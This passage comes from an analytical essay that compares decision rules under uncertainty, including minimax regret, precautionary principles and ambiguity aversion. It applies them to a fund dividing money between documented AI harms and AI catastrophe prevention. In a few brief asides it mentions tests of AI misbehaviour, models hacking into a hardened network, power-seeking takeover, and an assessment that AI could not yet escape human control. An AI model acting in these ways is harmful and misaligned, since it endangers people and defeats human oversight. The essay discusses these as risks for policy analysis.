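AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Nobody has a well-founded single figure, but the fund's advisers do have a range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks that complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers never face deep uncertainty, because any choice, including doing nothing, is a bet that implies some probability. Sunstein rightly answers such arguments by noting that his two Labradors also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, which doesn't make those probabilities a sound basis for action. But a fund that is confident the chance is below 5% would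 throw away useful information by acting as if the worst were certain.

How much people would give up depends on the remedy. Screening DNA orders is fairly cheap, whereas Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases altogether would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Choosing C over A would also mean a significant loss, of about 100 lives.

An AI catastrophe is unacceptable, and tests of hacking and misbehaviour show that at least some routes to one are realistic. The main obstacle to using maximin for AI is that the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and neither programme does. The measures that require little sacrifice leave the catastrophe possible, and those that might remove it, such as a permanent worldwide halt to advanced AI, require a very large one. A few narrow rules could still meet all the conditions. For example, governments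 would lose little by never letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons on its own authority, and this would close off that route to catastrophe.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. In a later example that bears directly on documented harms, a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still serious harms with probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any of them, but at a high price. If it followed maximin, it would start with the catastrophes and might run out of money before it dealt with a harm that was almost certain. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has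 an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent.

### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the difference from maximin with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, but in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

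| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the treatment might fail and also harm the animals. Minimax regret favours treatment, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved is the bigger mistake. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly cautious answer here. Like the treatment, Programme C has a definite cost and may make no difference.

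The economist Charles Manski recommends considering minimax regret when the evidence doesn't support a single probability. To apply it, the fund can work out the expected number of lives saved at each chance of catastrophe it takes seriously. Suppose A always saves 100, while C saves 1, 100 or 500 depending on that chance.

| Choice | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 5% | Largest regret |
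|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| All to C | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| About 20% to A, 80% to C | 79 | 0 | 79 | 79 |

If the fund must choose one programme, C wins, because the most it can lose by choosing C is 99 lives, compared with 400 for A. If it can split the money, and each dollar does equal good, a formula from Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the share for C that makes the largest regret as small as possible:

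(500 − 100) / [(500 − 100) + (100 − 1)] = 400/499, or about 80%.

With that split, the fund is sure to be partly wrong but can't be completely wrong. Restoring A's range of 80 to 120 lives barely changes the answer, to 78%. Maximin gives no such reason to split the money. A is sure to save 100 lives and C might save only 1, so everything goes to A. (Comparing the lowest expected values in this way is a rule of its own, maxmin expected value, which rests on an aversion to unknown probabilities.)

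The regret rule depends awkwardly on the ends of the range. If the advisers' highest figure were 1.5% instead of 5%, C would save at most 150 lives, the largest regret for A would fall to 50, and the rule would choose A. If one more adviser persuaded the fund to take 20% seriously, the largest regret for A would be 1,900 and C's share of a split budget would rise to 95%. The rule doesn't use the probabilities within the range, but someone still has to decide which probabilities to include, and the most extreme figure has the most influence.

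The choice also depends on whether the fund compares expected lives saved, as the table does, or actual outcomes. Actual outcomes include the case in which C's money would have prevented the catastrophe. In that case, choosing A would save nearly 10 million fewer lives than choosing C. If the fund compared actual outcomes, it would therefore choose C however unlikely that case was, which brings back Pascal's wager.

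Another weakness is that an option the fund doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose a third programme saves lives only if AI turns out to be safe. It saves 480 lives if the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, 100 if it is 1%, and none if it is 5%. The largest regret is now 400 for A, 479 for C and 500 for the third programme, so the fund switches from C to A, although neither has changed.

Economists have used the rule more extensively for climate change. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues found the best policy under each of 100 such models, then tested every policy under all 100. The policy with the smallest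 maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy that does best when all the models count equally. On average, exceeding the best level of emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon caused about four times as much regret as falling short of it by the same amount.

The same kind of imbalance favors C in the fund's example, where the possible regrets are 400 and 99. But Rennels and colleagues drew their range from published models of how warming affects the economy, while the fund's range comes from its advisers' opinions. The result also depends on the size of C's effect. If that effect were one part in ten thousand, C would save at most 50 lives, and A would be better at every probability in the range.

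### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before there is proof. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or permanent environmental harm may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection.

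If the fund adopted this version for AI, it couldn't reject Programme C merely because nobody has proved that a catastrophe is coming. It could still choose A on the grounds that A would do more good. It would also need some idea of how much C reduces the danger to tell whether C is "cost-effective".

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action. At the 1998 Wingspread Conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists declared that people should take precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this would require a company to show that a new model is safe enough before releasing it.

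The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle falls between these positions. It allows authorities to act when a scientific assessment has identified a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. It says they should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their measures as evidence arrives. It doesn't require companies to prove safety in every case, though it notes that some products, such as medicines and pesticides, already need approval before sale.

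In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Their argument has some support in a 2011 finding by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and extending that principle from seabed mining to AI would require further argument.

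The case that states are permitted to act is stronger. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists. By the same reasoning, a government could require safety tests without a majority of AI researchers agreeing that catastrophe is likely. But even a duty to act would not determine how to divide money between preventing catastrophe and addressing documented harms.

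There are also intermediate degrees of precaution. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, lists several that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. The mildest asks regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. The most aggressive tries to eliminate the worst case. Under the insurance version, the fund might choose C even if C was expected to save 90 lives and A 100, but probably not if C was expected to save only 10. Farber calls maximin a "blunt tool" when precaution is expensive, whereas the insurance version at least lets people debate how much to pay.

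### Plausible threats and proportionate measures

Unless a disaster has to be at least minimally plausible, anyone could stop any activity by imagining one. Phillips-Robins recalls the suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a strange form of matter that would collapse the Earth. If a bare possibility were enough, governments would have had to ban accelerators.

Phillips-Robins objects that a plausibility threshold reintroduces probabilities. An official might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and can't set either threshold without numbers. At that point, he argues, the official might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

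He is right that a threshold involves some judgement of probability, but that judgement can be much rougher than a cost-benefit analysis needs. The bioethicist David Resnik, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, asks whether scientific arguments support a threat, for example because it has precedents or fits well with what scientists already know. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid clearly meets this test, since researchers have watched models break into a hardened network. An AI takeover is more contentious because it also depends on disputed claims about power-seeking, but it is still far better supported than a stranger's threat to use magic. The fund can't use this test to determine whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, so plausibility can justify considering C but can't establish that C is better than A.

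*Proportionality* limits what precaution can justify. The Commission's communication, which Druzin and colleagues quote, defines it as fitting a measure to the authorities' chosen level of protection, and the aim is rarely zero risk. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that authorities should choose the least costly of the measures a precautionary principle can consistently support. If better protection against theft and a ban on new models would both meet a government's safety target, the government should require the protection. If only the ban would meet the target, the government would need to be far surer that the target justified a ban.

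### Documented harms with disputed causes

The precautionary principle comes partly from cases of ordinary injury, though in AI policy people usually invoke it for catastrophes. People exposed to asbestos were already ill with lung disease, but regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos was the cause. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

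Several present harms from AI are also uncertain. Some chatbot users have developed delusions or killed themselves, and nobody knows how often the chatbot contributed. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes. The European Union's Court of Justice held that lawmakers had to act once they learned of serious scientific information alleging that a relatively new product might endanger health. A regulator could use similar reasoning to require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line without waiting for a study that compares users with non-users, because the measure would cost little and a death is irreversible.

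It is not settled how much of the gap in young people's employment is due to AI. Precaution is harder to justify here, because slowing the use of AI at work could leave other workers without jobs or raises. Support for young people looking for work would be easier to justify, because it would help them whatever had caused the gap.

Precaution therefore doesn't automatically favour Programme C over Programme A. A fund that is willing to act despite uncertainty about whether an AI catastrophe will happen should be equally willing to act despite uncertainty about whether AI caused an injury. Where the cause is known, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, ordinary prevention is enough.

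### Does a strong principle forbid everything?

In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because there are often serious risks on both sides of a decision. Phillips-Robins gives the example of AI, which might design cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity. If any possible threat to health is enough to forbid an activity, the principle forbids a government both from allowing advanced AI and from preventing it.

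This objection defeats a principle that any risk can trigger. Most versions, however, apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are often far from equal. For the remaining cases, Steel proposes a consistency test, under which a precautionary principle must not forbid the measure it recommends. A government first decides how serious a threat must be and how much evidence it requires, then applies the same standard to any threat the remedy poses.

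Suppose a government decides to act on any credible threat to a million lives. An AI catastrophe is such a threat, but a halt to AI development might be one too. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent 2% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 1.2 million more deaths. If the government demanded enough evidence to exclude the lost cures, it might also exclude the catastrophe. Protecting models against theft is much easier to justify under this rule, because nobody has a credible account of how it would kill a million people. The government can therefore apply the rule consistently to support that protection, but to decide on a halt it would have to compare the two dangers directly.

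## What aversion to unknown probabilities recommends

The fund's advisers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe but only slightly about how many lives Programme A saves. Many people would take that as a reason to choose A, which shows *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones. Economists have worked out precise rules for acting on this preference. These rules favour A under some assumptions and Programme C under others that are no less reasonable.

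### Ellsberg's urns

The standard demonstration of aversion to unknown probabilities comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You choose an urn, draw a ball and win $100 if it is the winning colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

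No probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must think the other urn's chance of red is below 50%. By the same reasoning, they must think its chance of black is also below 50%, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and consistently. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and he thought them no less reasonable.

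### Two rules for unknown probabilities

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a mathematical foundation to the rule now known as *maxmin expected value*. You work out each option's expected value under every probability you take seriously, then pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose you think that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are the winning colour. Your expected winnings from that urn are then between $40 and $60, so you choose the known urn, where they are exactly $50. Maximin can't explain this preference, because you might win nothing from either urn.

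Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule exactly when their choices meet a short list of conditions. The condition that captures ambiguity aversion requires anyone who likes two bets equally to like a mixture of them at least as much. With the unknown urn, for example, splitting the prize into $50 on red and $50 on black pays $50 whichever colour is drawn, so a cautious person prefers it to $100 on either colour alone.

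A milder rule also gives some weight to the highest figure:

value = a × highest expected value + (1 − a) × lowest expected value.

If a is 0.25, the unknown urn is worth 0.25 × $60 + 0.75 × $40 = $45. Setting a to zero gives maxmin expected value. By convention, a person counts as ambiguity-averse if a is below 0.5 and ambiguity-seeking if it is above 0.5.

### A steady benefit or insurance against disaster

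The philosopher Lara Buchak has compared what aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity imply for charitable giving. In a simplified version of her example, the world scores −100 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the chance of disaster is 10%. A steady programme adds about 1.1 to the score if there is no disaster. An insurance programme cuts the chance of disaster to 9%. Each adds 1 to the expected score.

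A person who is averse to risk, in Buchak's sense, gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the formula. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function is the square of the chance, the results are:

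neither programme: −100 + 0.90² × 100 = −19.0

steady programme: −100 + 0.90² × 101.1 = −18.1

insurance: −100 + 0.91² × 100 = −17.2.

The insurance is now worth twice as much as the steady programme, 1.8 against 0.9. The steady programme is safe in the sense that the donor will almost certainly have helped, but it does nothing about the outcome a risk-averse person most wants to avoid.

Aversion to ambiguity has the opposite effect from aversion to risk. Suppose nobody knows how well the insurance works, and it might cut the chance of disaster by between zero and two percentage points. For someone who is neutral about risk, the insurance is worth between 0 and 2, so the steady programme's 1 is better if a is below 0.5. For someone who is averse to risk, the insurance is worth between 0 and 3.6, so the steady programme's 0.9 is better only if a is below about 0.25. The choice for someone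 averse to both risk and ambiguity therefore depends on which aversion is stronger.

The result about risk assumes that the disaster is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that human extinction might not be the worst outcome. Survival carries a small chance of a billion years of misery, and someone averse enough to risk might prefer extinction to that gamble. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the premises, and Pettigrew takes no position on whether they should. The argument has little bearing on Programme C, because the catastrophe in that case kills 10 million people and leaves nearly everyone else alive.

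It is also unclear whose attitude should count. Buchak thinks people should be very cautious when they choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Mogensen replies that this is hard to apply to future generations, because nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes when the choice affects who will exist.

### The fund's choice, calculated three ways

Suppose first that the fund judges each programme only by the lives its own money saves. Programme A saves between 80 and 120, and Programme C between 1 and 500. The weighted rule gives

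A: 120a + 80(1 − a) = 80 + 40a

C: 500a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 499a.

A and C have equal value when a is 79/459, or about 0.17. The fund should choose A below that point and C above it, so the rule favours A only if the fund is very averse to ambiguity. At an a of 0.3, the fund would still be averse, but it would value C at 151 lives and A at only 92. Buchak's result doesn't carry over because C could save up to 400 more lives than its best estimate of 100, but at most 99 fewer.

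The result also depends on the choice of formula. The formula Ellsberg proposed in 1961 combines the best estimate with the lowest figure and ignores the highest. A fund with 50% confidence in its best estimates would then value A at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90 lives and C at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. Under this formula, the fund would favor A unless it had complete confidence in its estimates.

Now suppose the fund cares about the total number of deaths, regardless of who prevents them, and the documented harm kills 1,000 people if nobody acts. The table adds those deaths to the expected deaths from the catastrophe. In the fourth column, C cuts the chance of catastrophe by exactly one part in a thousand. In the last column, the size of the cut is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to two parts in a thousand.

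| Chance of catastrophe | Neither programme | A | C, known effect | C, unknown effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,880–1,920 | 1,999 | 1,998–2,000 |
| 1% | 101,000 | 100,880–100,920 | 100,900 | 100,800–101,000 |
| 5% | 501,000 | 500,880–500,920 | 500,500 | 500,000–501,000 |

Whatever the fund does, the expected toll is highest if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so a fund that follows maxmin expected value compares the programmes at that chance. If C's effect is known, C then saves 500 lives while A can be sure of saving only 80, so the fund should choose C. The weighted rule also favours C for any a below about 0.78. Caution now favours C, although neither programme has changed, because the fund is comparing expected tolls instead of lives saved. In the first calculation, C's worst case was a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, at which C saves the fewest lives but the expected toll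 is lowest.

This result still depends on the highest probability the fund takes seriously. C beats A in the worst case only if that probability is above 0.8%, where C saves 80 lives.

In the third calculation, the fund still cares about total deaths but doesn't know how well C works. The worst case is now that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and C achieves nothing. The expected toll is then 501,000 under C and at most 500,920 under A, so A is better by 80 lives. The weighted rule favours A whatever the value of a, because the lowest total occurs when the catastrophe is very unlikely and C has almost nothing to prevent. This is a weakness of the rule. It uses only the highest and lowest totals, so it gives no weight to the possibility that the danger is high and C works well, in which case C would save 1,000 lives.

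The choice therefore depends on what the fund is unsure about. If it cares about total deaths, disagreement over the chance of a catastrophe is no reason to prioritize documented harms, and if it is also extremely cautious, that disagreement is a reason to choose C. Doubt about whether C works, however, is a reason to choose A. People often mention the two kinds of doubt together, as if both counted against spending on catastrophes.

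Buchak's insurance example fits this pattern because she makes the programme's effect ambiguous and keeps the chance of disaster fixed. If the fund knew the chance of catastrophe was 1% and was unsure only about C's effect, C would save between 0 and 200 lives. A would then be the better choice for any a below 0.5, just as her steady programme is.

A real programme against catastrophe would probably be closest to the third calculation, but evidence about the remedy could change the answer. C wins in the worst case if it is sure to save more than 80 lives when the chance of catastrophe is 5%. That requires cutting the chance by about one part in 6,250, a much smaller effect than one part in a thousand. In the earlier example of screening DNA orders, the fund assumed that 10% of the attackers whom screening blocked would give up for good. If everything else in that example is right, the fund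 could choose C once it was confident that at least 1.6% would give up, without having to settle the argument about the chance of catastrophe.

If Programme A's managers can't rule out that firms will ignore the remedy altogether, A's lowest expected value is also zero, and maxmin expected value gives no reason to prefer either programme. Under this rule, strong evidence of a harm gives a programme no advantage if its remedy is untested.

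Ambiguity aversion can also be a reason to divide money, but only when one programme does well in the cases where the other does badly. Buchak shows this with pairs of charities that depend on opposing theories. Imagine two AI safety programmes, each of which would save 100 lives if its own theory of how AI systems go wrong is correct. Exactly one theory is correct, and the chance that it is the first is somewhere between 25% and 75%. Giving all the money to either programme saves between 25 and 75 lives on average. Splitting it equally saves 50 on average whatever the chance is, so an ambiguity-averse fund should split it. A and C don't offset each other like this, because A saves about as many lives whether the catastrophe is likely or not.

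### Whether one's own difference should matter

The first two calculations disagree because they measure different things, so a fund needs to decide which to measure. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue for measuring the total. In their view, a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and wanting to be the one who improves it is a separate and less admirable wish. They imagine a man who can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he saves six people and 14 die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. A man who cared most about the difference he made would hope for the severe one. The first calculation is odd in the same way, because it counts as C's best case the one in which a catastrophe is most likely.

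Hoping for a disaster doesn't cause one, so they also give an example in which the preference does harm. Two people each bet on one of two urns like Ellsberg's, and someone will draw one ball from each urn. The first person wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the second wins if hers is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and slightly more, say 11, on the unknown one.

If the chance of either colour in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, each person can expect to save at least 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 lives by betting on it. The expected number for the known urn is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so two very cautious people both choose the known urn. One of them is bound to win, so together they save exactly 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have saved exactly 11. Because each is cautious about their own result, they save one fewer life together, even though their combined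 total was certain with either urn.

The urn example works because one person's loss is always the other's win, which isn't true of the fund's choice. If many funds chose A for the sake of their own records, they would have done better by all choosing C only if the chance of catastrophe turned out to be above about 1%. At 0.01%, choosing A would be far better. So the preference isn't certain to defeat its own purpose here, although it is with the urns. Greaves and colleagues say that this part of their argument isn't entirely watertight, and they allow that things other than benevolence may matter morally. Trustees who spend other people's money might owe donors good evidence of what it achieved.

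Donors might also feel that their giving means more if it is sure to have helped someone. Greaves and colleagues reply that if this meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it makes little sense to look for it in a preference that leaves people worse off. That seems right for a fund whose stated purpose is to save lives. Such a fund should judge by the total. As the third calculation shows, it can do so and still choose A if it seriously doubts that C works.

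### Caution and prevention in other fields

Even among people who care about the total, ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour prevention. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) gives simple conditions under which it makes a person spend more on reducing the size of a loss and less on making the loss less likely. A person who fears the higher probabilities expects to be poorer, and so feels the cost of prevention more. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* uses a different model, in which people pay before the uncertainty resolves, and derives plausible conditions under which both kinds of spending rise.

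In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, the climate economists Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni find that the direction also depends on how experts disagree. In their model, aversion to ambiguity tends to favour deeper emissions cuts if the cuts narrow the disagreement among experts, and shallower cuts if they widen it. To see which applies, they used interviews with 12 climate scientists about a possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents. Four of the scientists put the chance of a collapse at 5% or more if the world warms by a further 2°C by 2100. For 4°C, three put it at 40% or more, while others still put it at zero. The experts disagree less about a cooler world, so ambiguity aversion favours deeper cuts.

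Programme C has the same property in the second calculation. It cuts the chance of catastrophe by one part in a thousand, which takes more off a high estimate than a low one and so brings the advisers' figures slightly closer together. If C instead cut the chance by a fixed 0.001 percentage points, it would save 100 lives at every probability, and the advisers' disagreement would not affect the choice.

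### Is it irrational?

The best-known argument against ambiguity aversion uses another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, which seems a poor reason to reverse the preference. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie the standard theory of expected utility, made it a principle of rational choice that such an addition should not change which bet a person prefers.

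Ellsberg tried his examples on some leading theorists of his day. The economist Paul Samuelson's answers obeyed Savage's axioms, but Savage's own answers did not. People evidently don't make these choices just because they misunderstand the theory, though the choices could still be mistaken even if people stand by them after reflection.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, objected that a coin can remove the ambiguity. Someone who can bet on either colour in the two-colour urn can toss a coin to choose, and will then win half the time whatever the mix, so paying extra for the known urn would be a waste. This is a good objection where both bets are available, but the fund would need to pair C with a programme that saves more lives the less likely a catastrophe is, and A isn't one.

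A more general defence is that the axioms require more precision than the evidence allows. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high. When the fund counts its own lives saved, A is better at 0.01% and C is better at 5%, so the first standard doesn't rank them. Maxmin expected value is one way to rank them, and it will never favour a programme that does worse at every probability. Berger and colleagues likewise see nothing irrational in breaking Savage's axioms when experts disagree this much.

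That defence shows that some caution is permissible, but it doesn't make maxmin expected value attractive. If the fund judged programmes by the difference it made itself, the rule would require it to choose a programme certain to save two lives over Programme C, which might save only one but might save 500. The lowest probability would determine the choice even if only one adviser believed it. The weighted rule is less extreme, but nobody has a good argument for any particular value of a.

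Ambiguity aversion can also make people refuse free information. Suppose a cautious woman bets $100 on "black or yellow" in the three-colour urn. She has a two-thirds chance of winning whatever the mix, so her expected winnings are about $67. After the draw, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow and to let her change her bet to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one third but the chance of black could be zero, so she will switch. She would then win only if the ball is red or yellow, and before she hears the answer, the chance of that could be as low as one third. Because accepting the offer could lower her expected winnings to about $33, she would rather not be told.

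She knows in advance that if she listens, she will end up with the bet on "red or yellow" whatever she is told. That bet might have only a one-third chance of winning, so its lowest expected value is about $33. By her rule, she should pay up to $33 not to be told. Someone who maximised expected value with a single set of probabilities would never pay to avoid hearing a fact they could ignore.

The trouble arises because she lets the news change her plan. If she could commit to "black or yellow" beforehand, hearing the colour would not harm her. A fund can similarly write down what it will do for each possible result of a test or survey before it sees the result. It may then have to carry out a decision it would no longer make if it applied its rule afresh.

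## When to wait for better evidence

A fund that has decided how it will respond to each possible result still has to choose whether to hold its money until the result arrives. Governments face the same choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

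Regulators can act too early or wait too long on present harms as well as on catastrophes. New York's law on hiring software may be an example of acting too early, since it has produced few public audits and no evidence of fairer hiring. A regulator that did nothing about chatbots until researchers had followed users and non-users for several years would risk waiting too long.

Evidence also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues covered research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but this finding may not apply to later models.

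### What better evidence is worth

The *value of information* is the improvement someone can expect in a decision from getting evidence before making it. To calculate it for the fund, suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 5%, in which case Programme C saves 500 lives, or 0.01%, in which case it saves one. For C's expected benefit to stay at 100 lives, the weight w on the higher chance has to satisfy

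500w + 1 × (1 − w) = 100, so w = 99/499 = 0.198, or about one in five.

Programme A saves 100 lives either way, so without more evidence the fund can expect to save 100 whatever it does. If it could first find out which chance was right, it would choose C at 5% and A at 0.01%:

0.198 × 500 + 0.802 × 100 = 179.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 79 lives. All of this gain comes from the one-in-five chance that the fund would learn the danger is high. Otherwise it would learn that the danger is low and choose A, which it could have done anyway.

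No real study will be perfect. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever chance is correct. It then gives a "high" reading with probability

0.198 × 0.8 + 0.802 × 0.2 = 0.319.

About half of those readings are false alarms, because the low chance was four times as likely to begin with. C would still save about 249 lives on average after a high reading, so the fund should choose it. After a low reading, the probability that the chance is 5% falls to about 6%, C would save only 30, and the fund should choose A. Overall it can expect to save

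0.319 × 249 + 0.681 × 100 = 148.

The test is worth 48 lives. An error rate of one in five has removed about 40% of the value of knowing the truth.

Research has no value for a decision if no result would change the choice. If A saved 300 lives instead of 100, the fund would choose A even after a high reading, because C would still save only 249. The test would be worth nothing, although perfect knowledge would still be worth about 40 lives. If C cut the chance of catastrophe by only one part in ten thousand, it would save at most 50 lives, so nothing the fund learned about that chance would change its choice. The fund would do better to study whether C can be made more effective.

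### What the fund loses by waiting

Suppose delay destroys a share d of what either programme can achieve. Waiting pays only if the lives saved afterwards still exceed the 100 that the fund could save now:

with perfect knowledge: (1 − d) × 179 > 100, so d must be below about 44%

with the 80% test: (1 − d) × 148 > 100, so d must be below about 32%.

The same limits apply to money. If each dollar does as much good as the last and the test causes no delay, the fund could spend up to about $32 million of its $100 million on the test and still do more good than it would without it.

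The size of d depends on how long each programme would stay useful. If A's remedy would protect people evenly over ten years, until companies replaced the technology, a year's delay would remove a tenth of its benefit, and ten people the fund could have saved would die. If the technology would last only three years, the delay would remove a third of the benefit, which is too much to justify waiting for the test.

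For C, the useful period might be even shorter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models the time between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates this time at about 18 months if nobody slows development. If C's work were useful only during those months, and equally useful throughout, it would lose two-thirds of its value if C waited a year.

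Now suppose a year's delay costs A a tenth of its benefit and C two-thirds. With perfect knowledge, the fund could expect to save

0.198 × 167 + 0.802 × 90 = 105,

so waiting would barely be worthwhile. With the test, it wouldn't be. Even after a high reading, C would save only about 83 lives and A would save 90, so the fund would choose A whatever the test showed. It would have lost ten lives waiting for a result that it couldn't use.

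A fund with a yearly income has an easier choice, because it can spend this year's money on A while paying for the research, then use the result to guide next year's spending.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have studied similar choices for whole technologies, and they disagree about whether it is better to learn by being cautious or by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster will happen, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without it.

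In this model, gradual adoption is best. Industries where the damage would be smallest should adopt first, and in most cases adoption should speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. If the damage would be large, society should eventually be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

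An earlier version of the paper has a worked example. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years for it to arrive, and a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. A disaster that is coming has a 37% chance of not arriving in the first 20 years, so 20 quiet years reduce the chance that one is coming to

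(0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) = about 8%.

The 20% is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so the example shows how the model works but is a poor guide to how long to wait. Actual adoption has been much faster than in the example. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

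In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing their assumption about how society learns. In their model, evidence arrives at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does, which Gans calls "lab learning". He assumes instead that a harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

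An invented example with two periods shows why this matters. Suppose one period of full use is worth 1 if AI is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 35%. The expected value of one period is

0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05,

so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow AI at all. If full use reveals any harm, however, and the government can then withdraw the technology, it can allow full use in the first period and continue only if AI proves harmless:

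−0.05 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.60.

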